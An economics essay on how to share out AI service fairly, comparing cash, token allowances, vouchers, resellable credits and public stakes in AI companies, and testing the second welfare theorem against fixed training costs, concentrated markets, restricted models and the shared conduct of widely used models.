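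Governments can hardly stop people from topping up a token allowance, because a user can open a paid account with another company. Preventing top-ups is easier with quality. A weak answer can't be upgraded by adding a little money, so a person with a free account for a basic model generally has to pay the full price of a better one. The free account then works like public housing, although somebody with both accounts can still send easy questions to the free model. In *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution*, an earlier version of the work, Kang and Watt (2024) found that the best programme in such cases has three parts when poorer people want less. The poorest use a free basic version, people in the middle buy a subsidised one, and the richest buy privately. The drawback is that this programme reaches the poor by giving them something the rich would turn down.

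### Resale, and selling a share once

It is also hard to stop people from reselling credits. If Ines could resell her $200 of credits at full value, they would be as good as cash. If a buyer paid only 60 cents on the dollar, she would sell about $107 worth for $64, and the grant would be worth $149 to her instead of $125. Resale helps her, but it means credits can't be targeted by letting people choose whether to claim them, since everyone will claim a benefit they can sell. Providers could tie credits to a verified person, but they would struggle to stop that person from running a neighbour's requests for a fee.

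A separate argument supports preventing people from selling a whole entitlement, such as a lifetime's claim on AI companies. Such sales could return a society to the unequal budgets it started with, whereas reselling one month's credits does little harm because new ones arrive the next month. In 1992 Russia gave each citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money, or had no idea what the vouchers might become worth, and sold them quickly for very little. Alaska avoids this by keeping the state's oil wealth in a permanent fund that residents can't sell and paying each of them a yearly cash dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025.

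### Vouchers, token floors and free accounts

Krier proposes both general and earmarked support. His "agent vouchers" would work like Sweden's school vouchers, with the government paying and people choosing the provider. He would make them generous for democratic decisions, healthcare choices and planning an education, and would give nothing for arguments about garage parking. He recognizes that somebody central must write this list, which recreates the planner his essay is meant to replace. So he suggests a base allocation of compute that everyone can spend as they like, possibly with the vouchers on top.

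The vouchers are easier to defend than the base allocation because there is an argument from rights or need for the purposes they serve. A base allocation of compute has the same drawback as Ines's $200. If the aim is to respect people's priorities, cash lets them act on more of those priorities. Krier expects the cost of basic agents to fall towards zero, in which case little would be lost by giving people compute instead of cash.

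Frazier calls his monthly allowance a Token Floor. The US Treasury would buy AI service in bulk from certified providers at negotiated prices. The money would come either from a charge on the revenue of the largest AI developers or from the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and broadband access. He doesn't name a sum. At $20 a month, the usual price of a basic plan, accounts for all 342 million Americans would cost about $82 billion a year. The Universal Service Fund spends roughly $8 billion a year, or about $2 a month for each person, and any of that money moved to AI would be taken from rural broadband.

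But $2 a month may buy more than it seems to. In 2025 California State University agreed to pay about $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT accounts for some 460,000 students and 63,000 staff, or about $1.80 a month each. A student given $1.80 in cash could buy almost nothing with it. This discount is a strong argument for benefits in kind, and Kang and Watt's model leaves it out by assuming that governments pay the same price as everyone else. The seller can offer the discount partly because many account holders will rarely log in, and partly because it hopes to keep the students as customers after they graduate. A government that accepts the low price is therefore also helping one company win customers.

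Governments have considered similar deals. Estonia announced in February 2025 that it would give ChatGPT accounts to secondary school students, beginning with about 20,000 in the tenth and eleventh grades. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had discussed with Altman buying paid ChatGPT accounts for the whole country, at a cost of up to £2 billion. That is about £29 a person, compared with a list price of £240 a year. Kyle reportedly never took the idea very seriously.

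Some donors give both cash and AI credits. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had promised a $10,000 grant and free Claude credits to each of at least 400 charities hosting paid fellows under one scheme. The charities can spend the cash on whatever they lack, and the credits probably cost Anthropic less than their list price.

### From a slice of compute to a share of the companies

Altman's own view has changed. In 2024 he wondered on a podcast whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing capacity of a future model, GPT-7, which they could use, resell, or donate to cancer research. Because people could resell their share, it would be closer to cash than to a ration, but its value would rise and fall with the price of compute. It would also become more useful as models improved, unlike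 a fixed dollar payment.

Frazier objects that a single private company would control the benefit. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, fears that such private schemes replace citizenship with dependence on corporations. Letting people resell their slices weakens the objection only a little, because the company would still decide what a slice contained and whom to serve. An allowance that works with any provider, like Frazier's, largely avoids the problem, and cash avoids it completely.

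Altman later turned towards ownership. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes an interview with the comedian Theo Von in which Altman said he would want an ownership share in whatever AI creates, and called "universal basic wealth" better than basic income. By May 2026, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), he no longer believed that fixed cash payments alone would be enough, and favoured either universal basic compute or public wealth funds. Other AI executives have stayed closer to cash. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a basic income might become necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Elon Musk wants federal cheques that provide a "universal high income".

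The advantage of shares over cash and credits is that they pay most when AI companies do best, which may be when displaced workers need the money. But recipients' income could fall if the companies do badly. Recipients can get AI service from a share only by selling it or spending the dividend, so shares count as cash in the separation reply.

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, which they would pay in shares. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* puts the threshold at $200 million in annual AI sales. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and says that a 5% yearly dividend could pay everyone in America more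 than $1,000. WBOC reported that Altman had met Sanders shortly before the bill was introduced to discuss a public stake. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that, according to Vice President Vance, President Trump also supports a public stake but prefers "pre-distribution" to giving away cash.

The more modest British version is the National AI Dividend Fund, which Byrne (2026), a Labour MP, proposes in *A Piece of the Machine*. The fund would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helps a private company. Byrne is partly responding to public distrust, and he cites a King's College London poll in which only 7% of the public expected society to share the benefits of AI fairly.

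Companies have also made promises. In October 2026 Musk said he would give every child in America a share of SpaceX the following year, as The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reported. A day earlier Anthropic had announced its Public Benefit Fund. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund would start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders agreed, and the board could add a further 2% each time the company's value grew by another 50% from a set starting point. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations", so it is not yet a dividend and nobody has a claim on it.

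According to the company's share registration, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), Anthropic contributed 846,840,960 shares to a wholly owned subsidiary, and its board decides who gets what until it approves a governance structure for the fund. The fund is therefore very different from Sanders's proposal, in which a public body would hold the shares and use the votes.

### What each share would buy

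*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives an offer price of $83 for the company's stock market launch in November. At that price, the fund's 846.8 million shares are worth about $70 billion. If Anthropic divided all of it equally among Americans, each would get about $205, once. If the fund kept its shares and paid out 5% of their value a year, as Sanders would, each person would get about $10 a year. Sanders's fund would pay out 5% of $7 trillion, or $350 billion a year, which is $1,023 each.

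We can convert this into AI service using the list price of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the end of 2025, which was $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. A user whose model reads four tokens for every one it writes pays $45 for five million tokens, or $9 per million. Prices change with every release, so the token counts are only a rough guide.

| Payment per American | Months of a $20 plan | Tokens at $9 a million |
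|---|---|---|
| Sanders's dividend, $1,023 a year | 51 | 114 million |
| All of Anthropic's fund, $205 once | 10 | 23 million |
| A 5% dividend from Anthropic's fund, $10 a year | half a month | 1.1 million |

To check Maria's lease carefully, the model might read 20,000 tokens of documents ten times and write 20,000 tokens of notes and drafts. The reading would cost $1 and the writing 50 cents. Even the $10 dividend would pay for six such checks a year, and a single equal payment from the whole fund would pay for more than 130. At these prices, the budget is hardly the obstacle to this kind of help, and a government that wanted to guarantee it could cheaply provide it in kind.

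But an agent that used 50 million tokens to prepare a complicated case would cost $450 at the same rates. Sanders's dividend would pay for preparing two such cases a year if the recipient spent it on nothing else. A landlord with a hundred tenants could pay to have a case like this prepared against each of them and deduct the cost as a business expense.

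## Does the market for AI service meet the theorem's conditions?

Under the second welfare theorem, a government that has made everyone's budget fair through lump-sum transfers can leave the rest to the market, but only if production is convex, nobody can influence prices, and every good has a market. AI service fits none of these conditions well. Developers spend a great deal to train a model and very little to run it one more time, a few companies sell the strongest models, and the public can't buy some models at any price.

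### Training as a fixed cost

Suppose a model costs 1,000 to train and each unit of service costs 1 to provide. A hundred keen users each value a unit at 20, a hundred light users each value one at 5, and nobody wants more than one. Serving all 200 people costs 1,200 and is worth 2,500 to them, so in an efficient allocation the developer trains the model and everyone gets a unit.

Production in this example is not convex. The developer could do nothing, or it could spend 1,200 and supply 200 units. If production were convex, it could also do half of that and supply 100 units for 600. But 100 units cost 1,100, because the developer needs a full training run to produce a model.

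No price supports the efficient allocation. At a price of 1, sales bring in 200, which covers running the model but not training it, so the developer loses 1,000 and would rather close. At any higher price, a developer that took the price as given would want to sell without limit, because every extra unit would bring in more than it cost. Supply therefore never equals demand, and the market has no competitive equilibrium. AI is not unusual in this, since nearly all producers, most obviously airlines and power stations, have fixed costs that they could avoid by shutting down (*Yquilibrium*, 2023).

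A real developer chooses its own price. The lowest single price that covers its costs is 11, at which the keen users pay 1,100 altogether. The light users then don't buy the service, although it is worth 5 to each of them and costs 1 to provide, so the economy loses 4 on each of them, or 400 in total. The developer would have to charge 5 or less to attract them, but 200 sales at 5 would bring in 1,000 and cost 1,200.

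Fairer budgets would not reliably solve this. If the light users offered 5 because they were poor, and redistribution raised everyone's offer to at least 6, then 200 sales at 6 would cover the full cost. But the light users may have the same budgets as everyone else and simply have less use for the service. Then budgets are already fair, and a price of 11 still excludes a hundred people.

The size of the market matters more. With 10,000 users of each kind and the same training cost, a price of 1.05 would cover all costs and shut out nobody. So the loss could become trivial as AI spreads, provided that training budgets grow more slowly than sales. Those budgets are still very large. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimates in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that companies are spending on the use of AI at a rate of $177 billion a year. According to a Chinese newspaper's account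 of the same work, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* by 岳 (2026), the firm puts model development at $102.5 billion a year, or 58 cents for every dollar that companies spend on using AI.

### Hotelling's subsidy

*The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation* (Hotelling 1990, first published in 1938) proposed that railways charge marginal cost and that taxes cover their losses. In the example, the developer would charge 1 and the government would pay it 1,000. All 200 people would get a unit, and the total gain would rise from 900 to 1,300.

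Ronald Coase gave the debate its name in a 1946 article, "The Marginal Cost Controversy". One of his three main objections was that a government would struggle to learn which projects were worth their fixed cost. Suppose the keen users valued a unit at only 6. The service would be worth 1,100 in total, less than the 1,200 it cost, so nobody should train the model. But at a price of 1 the developer would still sell 200 units, as before. A price that had to cover the full cost would reveal the mistake.

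Coase also objected that people who never use the service would pay for those who do. This is a problem for the separation reply, because the subsidy would alter budgets that the government had just made fair. The government could tax users instead, but a tax on each unit would raise the price above marginal cost again, and a fixed charge on every user would amount to a subscription.

His last objection was that an income tax discourages work. In the example, the subsidy gains 400 and requires 1,000 of tax, so it is worth paying only if the tax wastes less than 40 cents per dollar raised. This objection does not apply to the conditional version of the reply, which assumes that governments can make lump-sum transfers. A government with that power could raise the 1,000 without discouraging work, though it would still have to decide which models to pay for.

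Frischmann and Hogendorn (2015), in *Retrospectives*, conclude that Coase's side won the original debate over marginal-cost pricing, but that how strong the case for it is depends on the industry. In AI, the case for public funding is probably strongest for models whose value is easy to judge in advance, such as one that reads a country's less common languages.

### Subscriptions and versions

Coase preferred a *two-part tariff*, in which each customer pays a fixed fee for access and then the marginal cost of each unit, so that people who have paid for access don't use the service too little. Suppose each keen user could also use a second unit worth 3 to them. Nobody would buy it at a price of 11. With a fee of 10 and a price of 1 per unit, every keen user would buy both units, and the economy would gain 200.

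But the fee doesn't help the light users. If only the keen users join, the fee has to be 10, and a light user would pay 11 for a unit worth 5. If all 200 users shared the training cost equally, the fee would be 5, and a light user would still pay 6. In Coase's example, a carrier takes goods along a road to a single customer, so each customer can pay for their own journey, while training is a common cost, and no part of it belongs to any one user. Two-part tariffs are still used in electricity and gas bills, but as Essential Scholars (2023) notes, they don't settle how to divide common costs among customers.

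*Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) works out the most profitable way to sell tokens to customers with different needs. The seller should offer a menu of budgets, which buyers then spend on different kinds of tokens at marginal cost. The paper finds similar arrangements in the pricing of OpenAI, Anthropic and the software platform GitHub. A menu that maximises profit may exclude people who value the service above its running cost.

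The developer could include the light users by charging people different amounts. If keen users paid 10 and light users 2, the developer would cover its cost of 1,200 and all 200 people would gain. *Frisch, Hotelling, and the Marginal-Cost Pricing Controversy* (2013) opens with a passage from 1849 in which the French engineer Jules Dupuit argues that the best road toll would charge travellers in proportion to their benefit, because it would keep nobody off the road. He thought this impractical because travellers would lie about how much they benefited.

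Personal prices also bring back some of the envy that equal budgets remove. A keen user who pays 10 for what a light user gets for 2 would rather have the light user's purchase and the extra 8.

Developers can avoid both problems by selling two versions and letting everyone choose. Suppose a weaker model also costs 1 per unit to run, and is worth 11 to a keen user and 4 to a light one. The developer charges 10 for the full model and 2 for the weaker one. A keen user gains 10 from the full model and only 9 from the weaker one, so keen users have no reason to pretend to be light users, and nobody envies anybody. But light users get a worse service than the developer could have given them.

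| Way of paying for the model | People served | Developer's profit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 1, no subsidy | 200 if it stays open | −1,000 | 1,300 |
| Single price of 11 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Fee of 10, then 1 per unit | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| 10 for keen users, 2 for light users | 200 | 0 | 1,300 |
| Full model at 10, weaker one at 2 | 200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Single price of 20 | 100 | 900 | 900 |

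The last row shows the single price that a developer without rivals would choose. Adding the weaker model would then reduce the developer's profit from 900 to 500. Light users would pay at most 4 for that model, and keen users would gain 7 by buying it at that price, so the developer would have to cut the price of the full model to 13 to keep them on it. The weaker model would be profitable only if it were worth less than 7 to a keen user, which gives the developer a reason to make it worse. Dupuit thought railway companies left the roofs off third-class carriages for the same reason, to frighten away passengers who could afford second class and not to save the price of a roof.

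Selling different versions of a service can spread its fixed cost reasonably well when competition holds profits down. Without competition, a seller can use the same technique to give poorer or less interested customers deliberately bad service, even if everyone's budget is fair.

### What the theorem becomes without convexity

Economists have tried to extend the second theorem to economies with fixed costs. Ceparano and Quartieri (2018), in *A Second Welfare Theorem in a Non-convex Economy*, describe the main approach, which Roger Guesnerie began in 1975 and Jean-Marc Bonnisseau and Bernard Cornet extended in 1988. Under suitable conditions, every efficient allocation still has prices at which no firm would gain by making slightly more or slightly less, and no person could be as well off for less money by slightly changing their bundle.

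The efficient allocation in the example passes this test at a price of 1, because one more unit would bring in 1 and cost 1. But the test ignores large changes, and the developer could save 1,000 by closing. In a convex economy, a firm that can't gain by small changes can't gain by large ones either, which is why the original theorem works without anyone directing firms. Without convexity, somebody has to cover the firm's losses and order it to follow the pricing rule. *The Second Welfare Theorem in Nonconvex Economies Revisited* (Cornet, 2026) extends such a rule to more economies, including ones where the limits on production have inward kinks, but firms still follow the marginal rule instead of maximising profit.

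Passing the small-change test doesn't guarantee efficiency either. Hammond and Villar (1998), in *Efficiency with Non-Convexities*, note that an economy can follow marginal-cost pricing, with suitable lump-sum redistribution, and still have an inefficient allocation. In the case where keen users valued a unit at only 6, nobody would gain by a small change at a price of 1 with a subsidy, but everyone could be better off if the developer had never trained the model and the government had shared out the savings.

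Hammond and Villar recover versions of both welfare theorems by treating a large set-up cost as a public decision, like whether to build a railway. Once people have decided which projects go ahead, the rest of the economy is convex and ordinary markets can run it. Hammond and Villar describe two ways to decide. People can keep amending the plan, including the taxes that pay for it, until no further change has everyone's support. Or each person can face a charge that depends on what is built, with the charges set so that everyone prefers the same plan.

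In the example, a charge of 9 on each keen user and 1 on each light user would raise the 1,000, and all 200 people would vote to train the model. The market would then sell units at 1. This comes close to the separation reply, but people would decide collectively, outside the market, whether the model exists, and spending would decide only who uses it. It also brings back the problem of hidden information, because keen users could lower their charge by claiming to be light users.

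Nonconvex preferences cause much less trouble. *The Second Welfare Theorem with Nonconvex Preferences* (Anderson, 1988) proves that in an economy without production, transfers and prices can leave everyone as well off as intended, except for at most as many people as there are goods. With two goods and a million people, there would be at most two exceptions.

### How much power sellers have over prices

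The theorem assumes that sellers take prices as given, so a seller that charged a little more than its rivals would lose nearly all its customers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how customers respond to prices using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where businesses and programmers buy access to many companies' models. When a provider raised the price of a model by 1%, token sales fell by only slightly more than 1%. This estimate measures day-to-day responses, and customers probably react more over several months, but it is very far from what the theorem assumes.

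The market also has few large sellers. 岳 reports that, by Menlo's estimate, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 69% of companies' spending on the use of AI, up from 50% a year earlier. In the narrower market for direct access to models by software, Anthropic has 55% of spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and based its report partly on a survey of nearly 400 US executives. Other measures rank the companies differently. Marshall (2026) reports in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that, of 162 companies, 33% mainly used OpenAI's platform to build AI agents, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's.

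A common index of market concentration adds up the squares of all the sellers' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Menlo's market-share figures give about 4,100, up from about 2,800 a year earlier. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that the index instead fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, which is still above the threshold.

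The market's leaders change often, which limits what any of them can charge. Demirer and colleagues found that a leading model usually held first place on OpenRouter for only a few months, and that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in 2025. But customers moved between models less than this suggests. Over half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of those that used several gave over 90% of their work to one of them.

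*Open-weight models* are the strongest check on prices. Developers publish them so that any company with enough chips can run them and sell the service. More than 20 companies offer some of these models, so this part of the market comes closest to price-taking. According to 岳, open-weight models cost businesses an average of 13 cents per million tokens, against 70 cents for closed ones. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models that scored equally well on tests.

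Most customers still pay the higher price. Open-weight models process 19% of US companies' tokens but receive only 4% of their spending, down from 6% a year earlier. Part of the explanation must be that customers see differences in quality that tests don't capture. Du calculates that the price of the cheapest class of models halves about every 13 months, while flagship prices show no steady decline. A person with a fair budget can therefore buy last year's abilities at close to their running cost, but pays whatever the seller chooses for the newest ones.

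When 20 companies compete to run the same open-weight model, the price falls towards the cost of running it, as Hotelling wanted, but no government pays the developer the subsidy he proposed. Someone else, such as investors or another part of the developer's business, has to cover the cost of training. If they stop, the cheap competition will gradually disappear as the published models become outdated.

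Large customers don't all face the same price. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that both companies give discounts, but that Anthropic takes a hard line once customers have used up the tokens they bought, while OpenAI is more flexible. So two customers with the same budget may get different amounts of service because one bargains better.

### Computing capacity

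Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of these companies compete with their own customers. Google, for example, develops its own models and supplies much of Anthropic's capacity.

But the developers don't control most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, and thinks the leading developers together used less than half. Other companies can therefore rent capacity and run open-weight models on it, although Epoch AI expects the leading developers' share to grow.

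A shortage of capacity doesn't in itself violate the theorem, because a higher price can allocate a fixed supply efficiently. But providers often ration in other ways. In August 2025, OpenAI published an order of priority that ranked kinds of customer, and usage limits stop people who would pay for a few more hours. In those cases, people can't use a fair budget to show how much they want the service.

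The owner of scarce capacity may also profit from keeping it scarce, a problem that *The Inefficiency of Marginal-Cost Pricing and The Apparent Rigidity of Prices* analyses. Suppose the developer in the example has already trained its model and is deciding how much capacity to build, at a cost of 1 per unit. With 200 units it has to charge 5 to sell them all, and earns 800 after paying for capacity. With 100 units it can charge 20 and earn 1,900. The paper suggests a contract that charges buyers the marginal cost but pays the seller the full long-run cost per unit, so that the seller can't gain by building too little.

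Companies don't seem to be limiting capacity to keep prices up now. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that the five large hyperscalers are increasing infrastructure spending by about 70% a year, while the cash from their businesses grows by about 23%. They appear to fear falling behind their rivals more than low prices. This could change if a crash ruined most of them and only a few survived.

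The legal scholar Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, is concerned that Meta itself will decide how to split its capacity. Meta promises to devote most of it to people's own goals and the rest to improving its AI. She suggests applying rules that the United States has long used for telephone networks and utilities, such as a duty to serve all customers without discrimination. In an economy with fair budgets, such a rule would help ensure that the same money buys the same service from every seller. It wouldn't add capacity or lower a price that was too high for everybody.

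### When money doesn't buy access

Some of the most capable models have no public price. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company gave access to selected organisations, including large technology companies, so they could repair their systems first.

A regional hospital with the same budget as one of the selected companies, and a greater need to check its software, couldn't have bought the model. The theorem requires a market for every good, and the hospital would have had no market for this one. This kind of restriction may well be right, since an attacker who bought the model could harm third parties. But the developer then compares different people's claims and decides who comes first, which the separation reply was meant to avoid.

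Outsiders can still benefit if an organisation with access sells them the results, for example by scanning the hospital's software for a fee. That restores a market for the service, though not for the model itself. The price the hospital pays then depends on how many organisations have access, because a single one could charge whatever it liked.

### What buyers can't see or insure

Even with many sellers and no fixed costs, markets can fail because buyers lack information. Suppose half the legal AI services on sale are careful and half are careless. Careful service costs 10 per case and is worth 20 to Maria, while careless service costs 2 and is worth 4. Maria can't tell them apart, so she will pay at most their average value, 12. At that price, careful providers earn 2 per case and careless ones earn 10, which attracts more careless providers. Once careless providers make up more than five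 eighths of the market, Maria will pay less than the 10 that careful service costs, and the careful providers will leave.

In 1986 Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz proved that when information is imperfect or some risks can't be insured, a competitive equilibrium is usually not even the best outcome possible under those limitations. Some set of taxes and subsidies could make everyone better off, even if the government knows no more about individuals than market participants do. For example, each careless provider lowers the price that careful ones can charge, and has no reason to take that loss into account.

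Many risks around AI service also can't be insured. A small firm that builds its business on one company's model usually can't buy protection against that company withdrawing the model or doubling its price in three years. A fair budget today won't fill this gap, though longer contracts might. A public test of how often each service gets tenancy law wrong could help Maria more than extra money.

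## Can spending decide how a shared model behaves?

Spending could direct both how much work AI does for each person and how a widely used model behaves. The work can be divided. Compute used for the dog video can't also be used for Maria's lease, so people can buy different amounts of it. The model's behaviour is mostly shared, because a developer usually trains one model for a great many customers, with largely the same defaults, refusals and underlying values for all of them. If Maria buys more tokens than her neighbour, she gets more work from a model that is equally honest with both of them. The second welfare theorem in its usual form covers only goods that can be divided among people.

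### Conduct as a public good

A *public good* is the same for everyone, and one person's use does not use it up. Samuelson gave the idea its modern form in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* adds a second condition that economists now usually require, which is that nobody can keep others from benefiting. National defence meets both. A film in a cinema meets only the first, because the cinema can turn away people without tickets.

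A company can charge customers for how its model behaves, much as a cinema can charge for a film, because it can close their accounts. For everyone else, the model's conduct is more like national defence. If a model refuses to help with fraud, people who have never used it are safer, and the company has no way to charge them for that.

People buying bread all face one price and choose different amounts, but people sharing a model all get the same behavior. If each person is to pay what that behavior is worth to them, the prices have to differ.

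### Personal prices

The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl worked out such prices in 1919. Suppose it costs 9 to train a model to admit when it is unsure, and three users value this behaviour at 6, 3 and 3. None of them would buy it alone, although together they value it at 12. If each user pays three quarters of what the behaviour is worth to them, they pay 4.5, 2.25 and 2.25, which covers the cost of 9 and leaves all three better off. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) uses the same principle that people pay in proportion to how much they benefit.

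A flat fee of 3 from each user would also raise 9 here, but if the valuations were 7, 3 and 2, only personal prices would cover the cost.

When a behaviour is all-or-nothing, many sets of personal prices will work. Lindahl's rule is stricter if the developer can supply a little more or less of the behaviour. Each person's price for one more unit equals what that unit is worth to them, and the developer keeps adding units until those prices together just cover the cost of the next one.

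Hammond shows that both welfare theorems carry over to this setting. He treats each person as buying a private copy of the shared conduct at their own price, and assumes the producer can only make identical copies. This turns the public good into many private ones, so the usual proofs apply. If their conditions hold, suitable transfers and personal prices can support any efficient combination of AI service and model conduct, apart from the same extreme cases as before.

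Some prices may have to be negative, because people often dislike a behaviour that others want, such as a model volunteering moral advice. If three users valued the advice at 8, 6 and −2, it would be worth building at a cost of 9. But the third user would need a payment of at least 2, so the other two would have to raise at least 11 between them.

Fair budgets matter as much for a shared model as they do for bread. If the first user's 6 reflects twice the money rather than twice the interest, Lindahl's method gives that user's tastes double weight. Knut Wicksell, the Swedish economist whose 1896 work Lindahl developed, recognised this. According to *Public Expenditures*, he began by assuming a proper distribution of income, because otherwise nobody could divide the cost of public goods justly. Voters would then look for a spending plan, and a way of paying for it, that everyone could accept.

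### Why users would understate

Suppose the second user claims the behaviour is worth nothing to them. The other two still value it at 9 in total, so the developer builds it and charges them 6 and 3. The second user pays nothing and gains 3, instead of the 0.75 they would gain by being honest. The third user has the same incentive. If both claim to value it at nothing, the total is only 6, so the developer doesn't build it and all three gain nothing.

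Samuelson made this problem famous, and he traced the theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. According to J. Daniel Hammond in *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson believed he had shown the "fatal inability of any decentralized market or voting mechanism" to find the best outcome. He still thought someone who knew everybody's true valuations could find it.

Having more users doesn't help. The theorem assumes that people take prices as given, but with personal prices each user is the only buyer at their own price, so this assumption doesn't hold even approximately. A larger group also makes it more tempting for users to understate how much they value the model's behavior, since any one person's report is less likely to decide whether the developer goes ahead.

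Economists have since designed rules that reward honesty. In the Groves-Clarke mechanism, each of the three users would first pay a third of the cost, which is 3. Their net valuations are then 3, 0 and 0. If the developer builds the behaviour, each user also receives the sum of the other users' declared net valuations, so the first user receives 0 and the others 3 each. Everyone ends up 3 better off, which equals the whole group's gain before these payments, so nobody can profit by misleading the group. However, the payments come to 6, twice that gain, and with a million users they would be nearly a million times the gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, other versions avoid these payments but waste resources.

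Groves and Ledyard (1980), in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods*, studied a different rule. Its result is efficient even though people are free to lie, as long as they reach an equilibrium where nobody can gain by changing only their own report. It is hard to see how a chatbot's customers would find that equilibrium.

People are not always as selfish as these models assume. In a typical experiment, ten students get €10 each and can put any amount into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each euro given returns only 20 cents to the giver, though the group does best if everyone gives everything. Students still tend to give 40% to 60% of their money. They give less as the game is repeated, and more if they can talk face to face. A voluntary fund for better model conduct would therefore probably raise some money, but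 users scattered around the world are in a worse position than these students to keep it going.

### What personalisation can take back

Technology can change whether a good is public or private. Radio was a public good until broadcasters could encrypt it. Personalisation could likewise make much of a model's behaviour a private good, because each user could choose the tone, the length of answers and how much the model argues without imposing those choices on others.

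Krier describes three layers of control. The law sets the limits, companies compete by offering different terms within them, and each user adjusts an agent to their own values. He expects competition to be the main force that keeps agents loyal, because dissatisfied users can leave.

Competition works well for large enough groups. Suppose three more users want the opposite behaviour and also value it at 6, 3 and 3. Two companies can each train a model at a cost of 9, and all six users get what they want. But if only two people want the opposite behaviour and value it at 3 each, no company can recover the cost of training a model for them. As with other fixed costs, fairer budgets might not solve this, but cheaper ways to adapt a model would help.

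Even with many products and settings, some behaviour stays shared. The developer chooses which settings exist, and anyone who never changes them gets the default. Krier himself expects many specialised agents to descend from a few common ancestors, so products that look like rivals may share behaviour inherited from those few models. Some refusals also can't sensibly be left to each user. If a fraudster could switch off a model's refusal to write convincing fake invoices, that choice would harm the people who received them.

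### People affected by someone else's AI

An *external effect* is an effect on someone who is not party to a transaction. In Krier's example, an AI agent plans a truck's route for a delivery company, and the truck takes a short cut down a street where its fumes reach a child with asthma.

Suppose everyone has a fair budget, the short cut saves the company $3, and the residents together would pay $5 to keep the truck away. What happens depends on who holds a right to the street and whether the company and the residents can bargain.

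| Starting position | What the truck does | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| The company may use the street, and nobody can bargain | Takes the short cut, for a net loss of $2 | Nobody |
| The company may use the street, and the two sides can bargain | Goes round | The residents pay the company between $3 and $5 |
| The residents may close the street, and the two sides can bargain | Goes round | Nobody |

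In the first row, fair budgets don't help the residents, because nobody is selling what they want to buy. In the second, they can buy clean air, but doing so leaves them poorer. Only in the third does the company have to ask them. Such a right is therefore part of a person's endowment, and a government that equalised money without settling these rights would leave part of the distribution undecided.

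Who starts with the right can also change the truck's route, just as Maria would have kept the block of compute if she had owned it from the start. Krier points out that people often demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. If the residents would pay only $2 to keep the truck out but would want $5 to let it in, the truck takes the short cut when the company starts with the right and goes round when the residents do. Krier calls the starting allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and leave any changes to democratic politics.

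### Agents that bargain

Coase, who criticized Hotelling's subsidy, also argued that people could settle such conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Bargaining is usually neither cheap nor easy. The residents would have to notice the trucks, find the company, agree among themselves on a price, and make the company keep its word.

Krier argues that AI agents could do all this cheaply. Each resident's agent would estimate how much fumes harm that person at a given hour. The truck's agent would receive a price for entering the street and compare it with the cost of a detour, and automated escrow could hold the payment. If a neighbour went into labour, every agent could lower its price to clear the way. In a poor district, 10,000 people who could never have organised themselves in time could jointly quote a price to a factory that wanted to pollute more.

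In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) also expect agents to make it cheaper to find out what people want and to enforce agreements. They describe a small existing market of this kind, in which the internet company Cloudflare lets website owners charge AI agents for crawling their pages. An agent's owner then has to pay for a burden that used to fall on the site. The charge works because the site can block an agent that doesn't pay, just as the residents in the third row could close their street.

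But bargaining can fail even when transaction costs are low. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes one agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and another that walks away after two. They never reach a deal, even if it would benefit both. If a dozen agents ask for the same licence at once, the seller's agent may mistake this for high demand and raise the price until they all give up. Better programming could probably prevent both failures.

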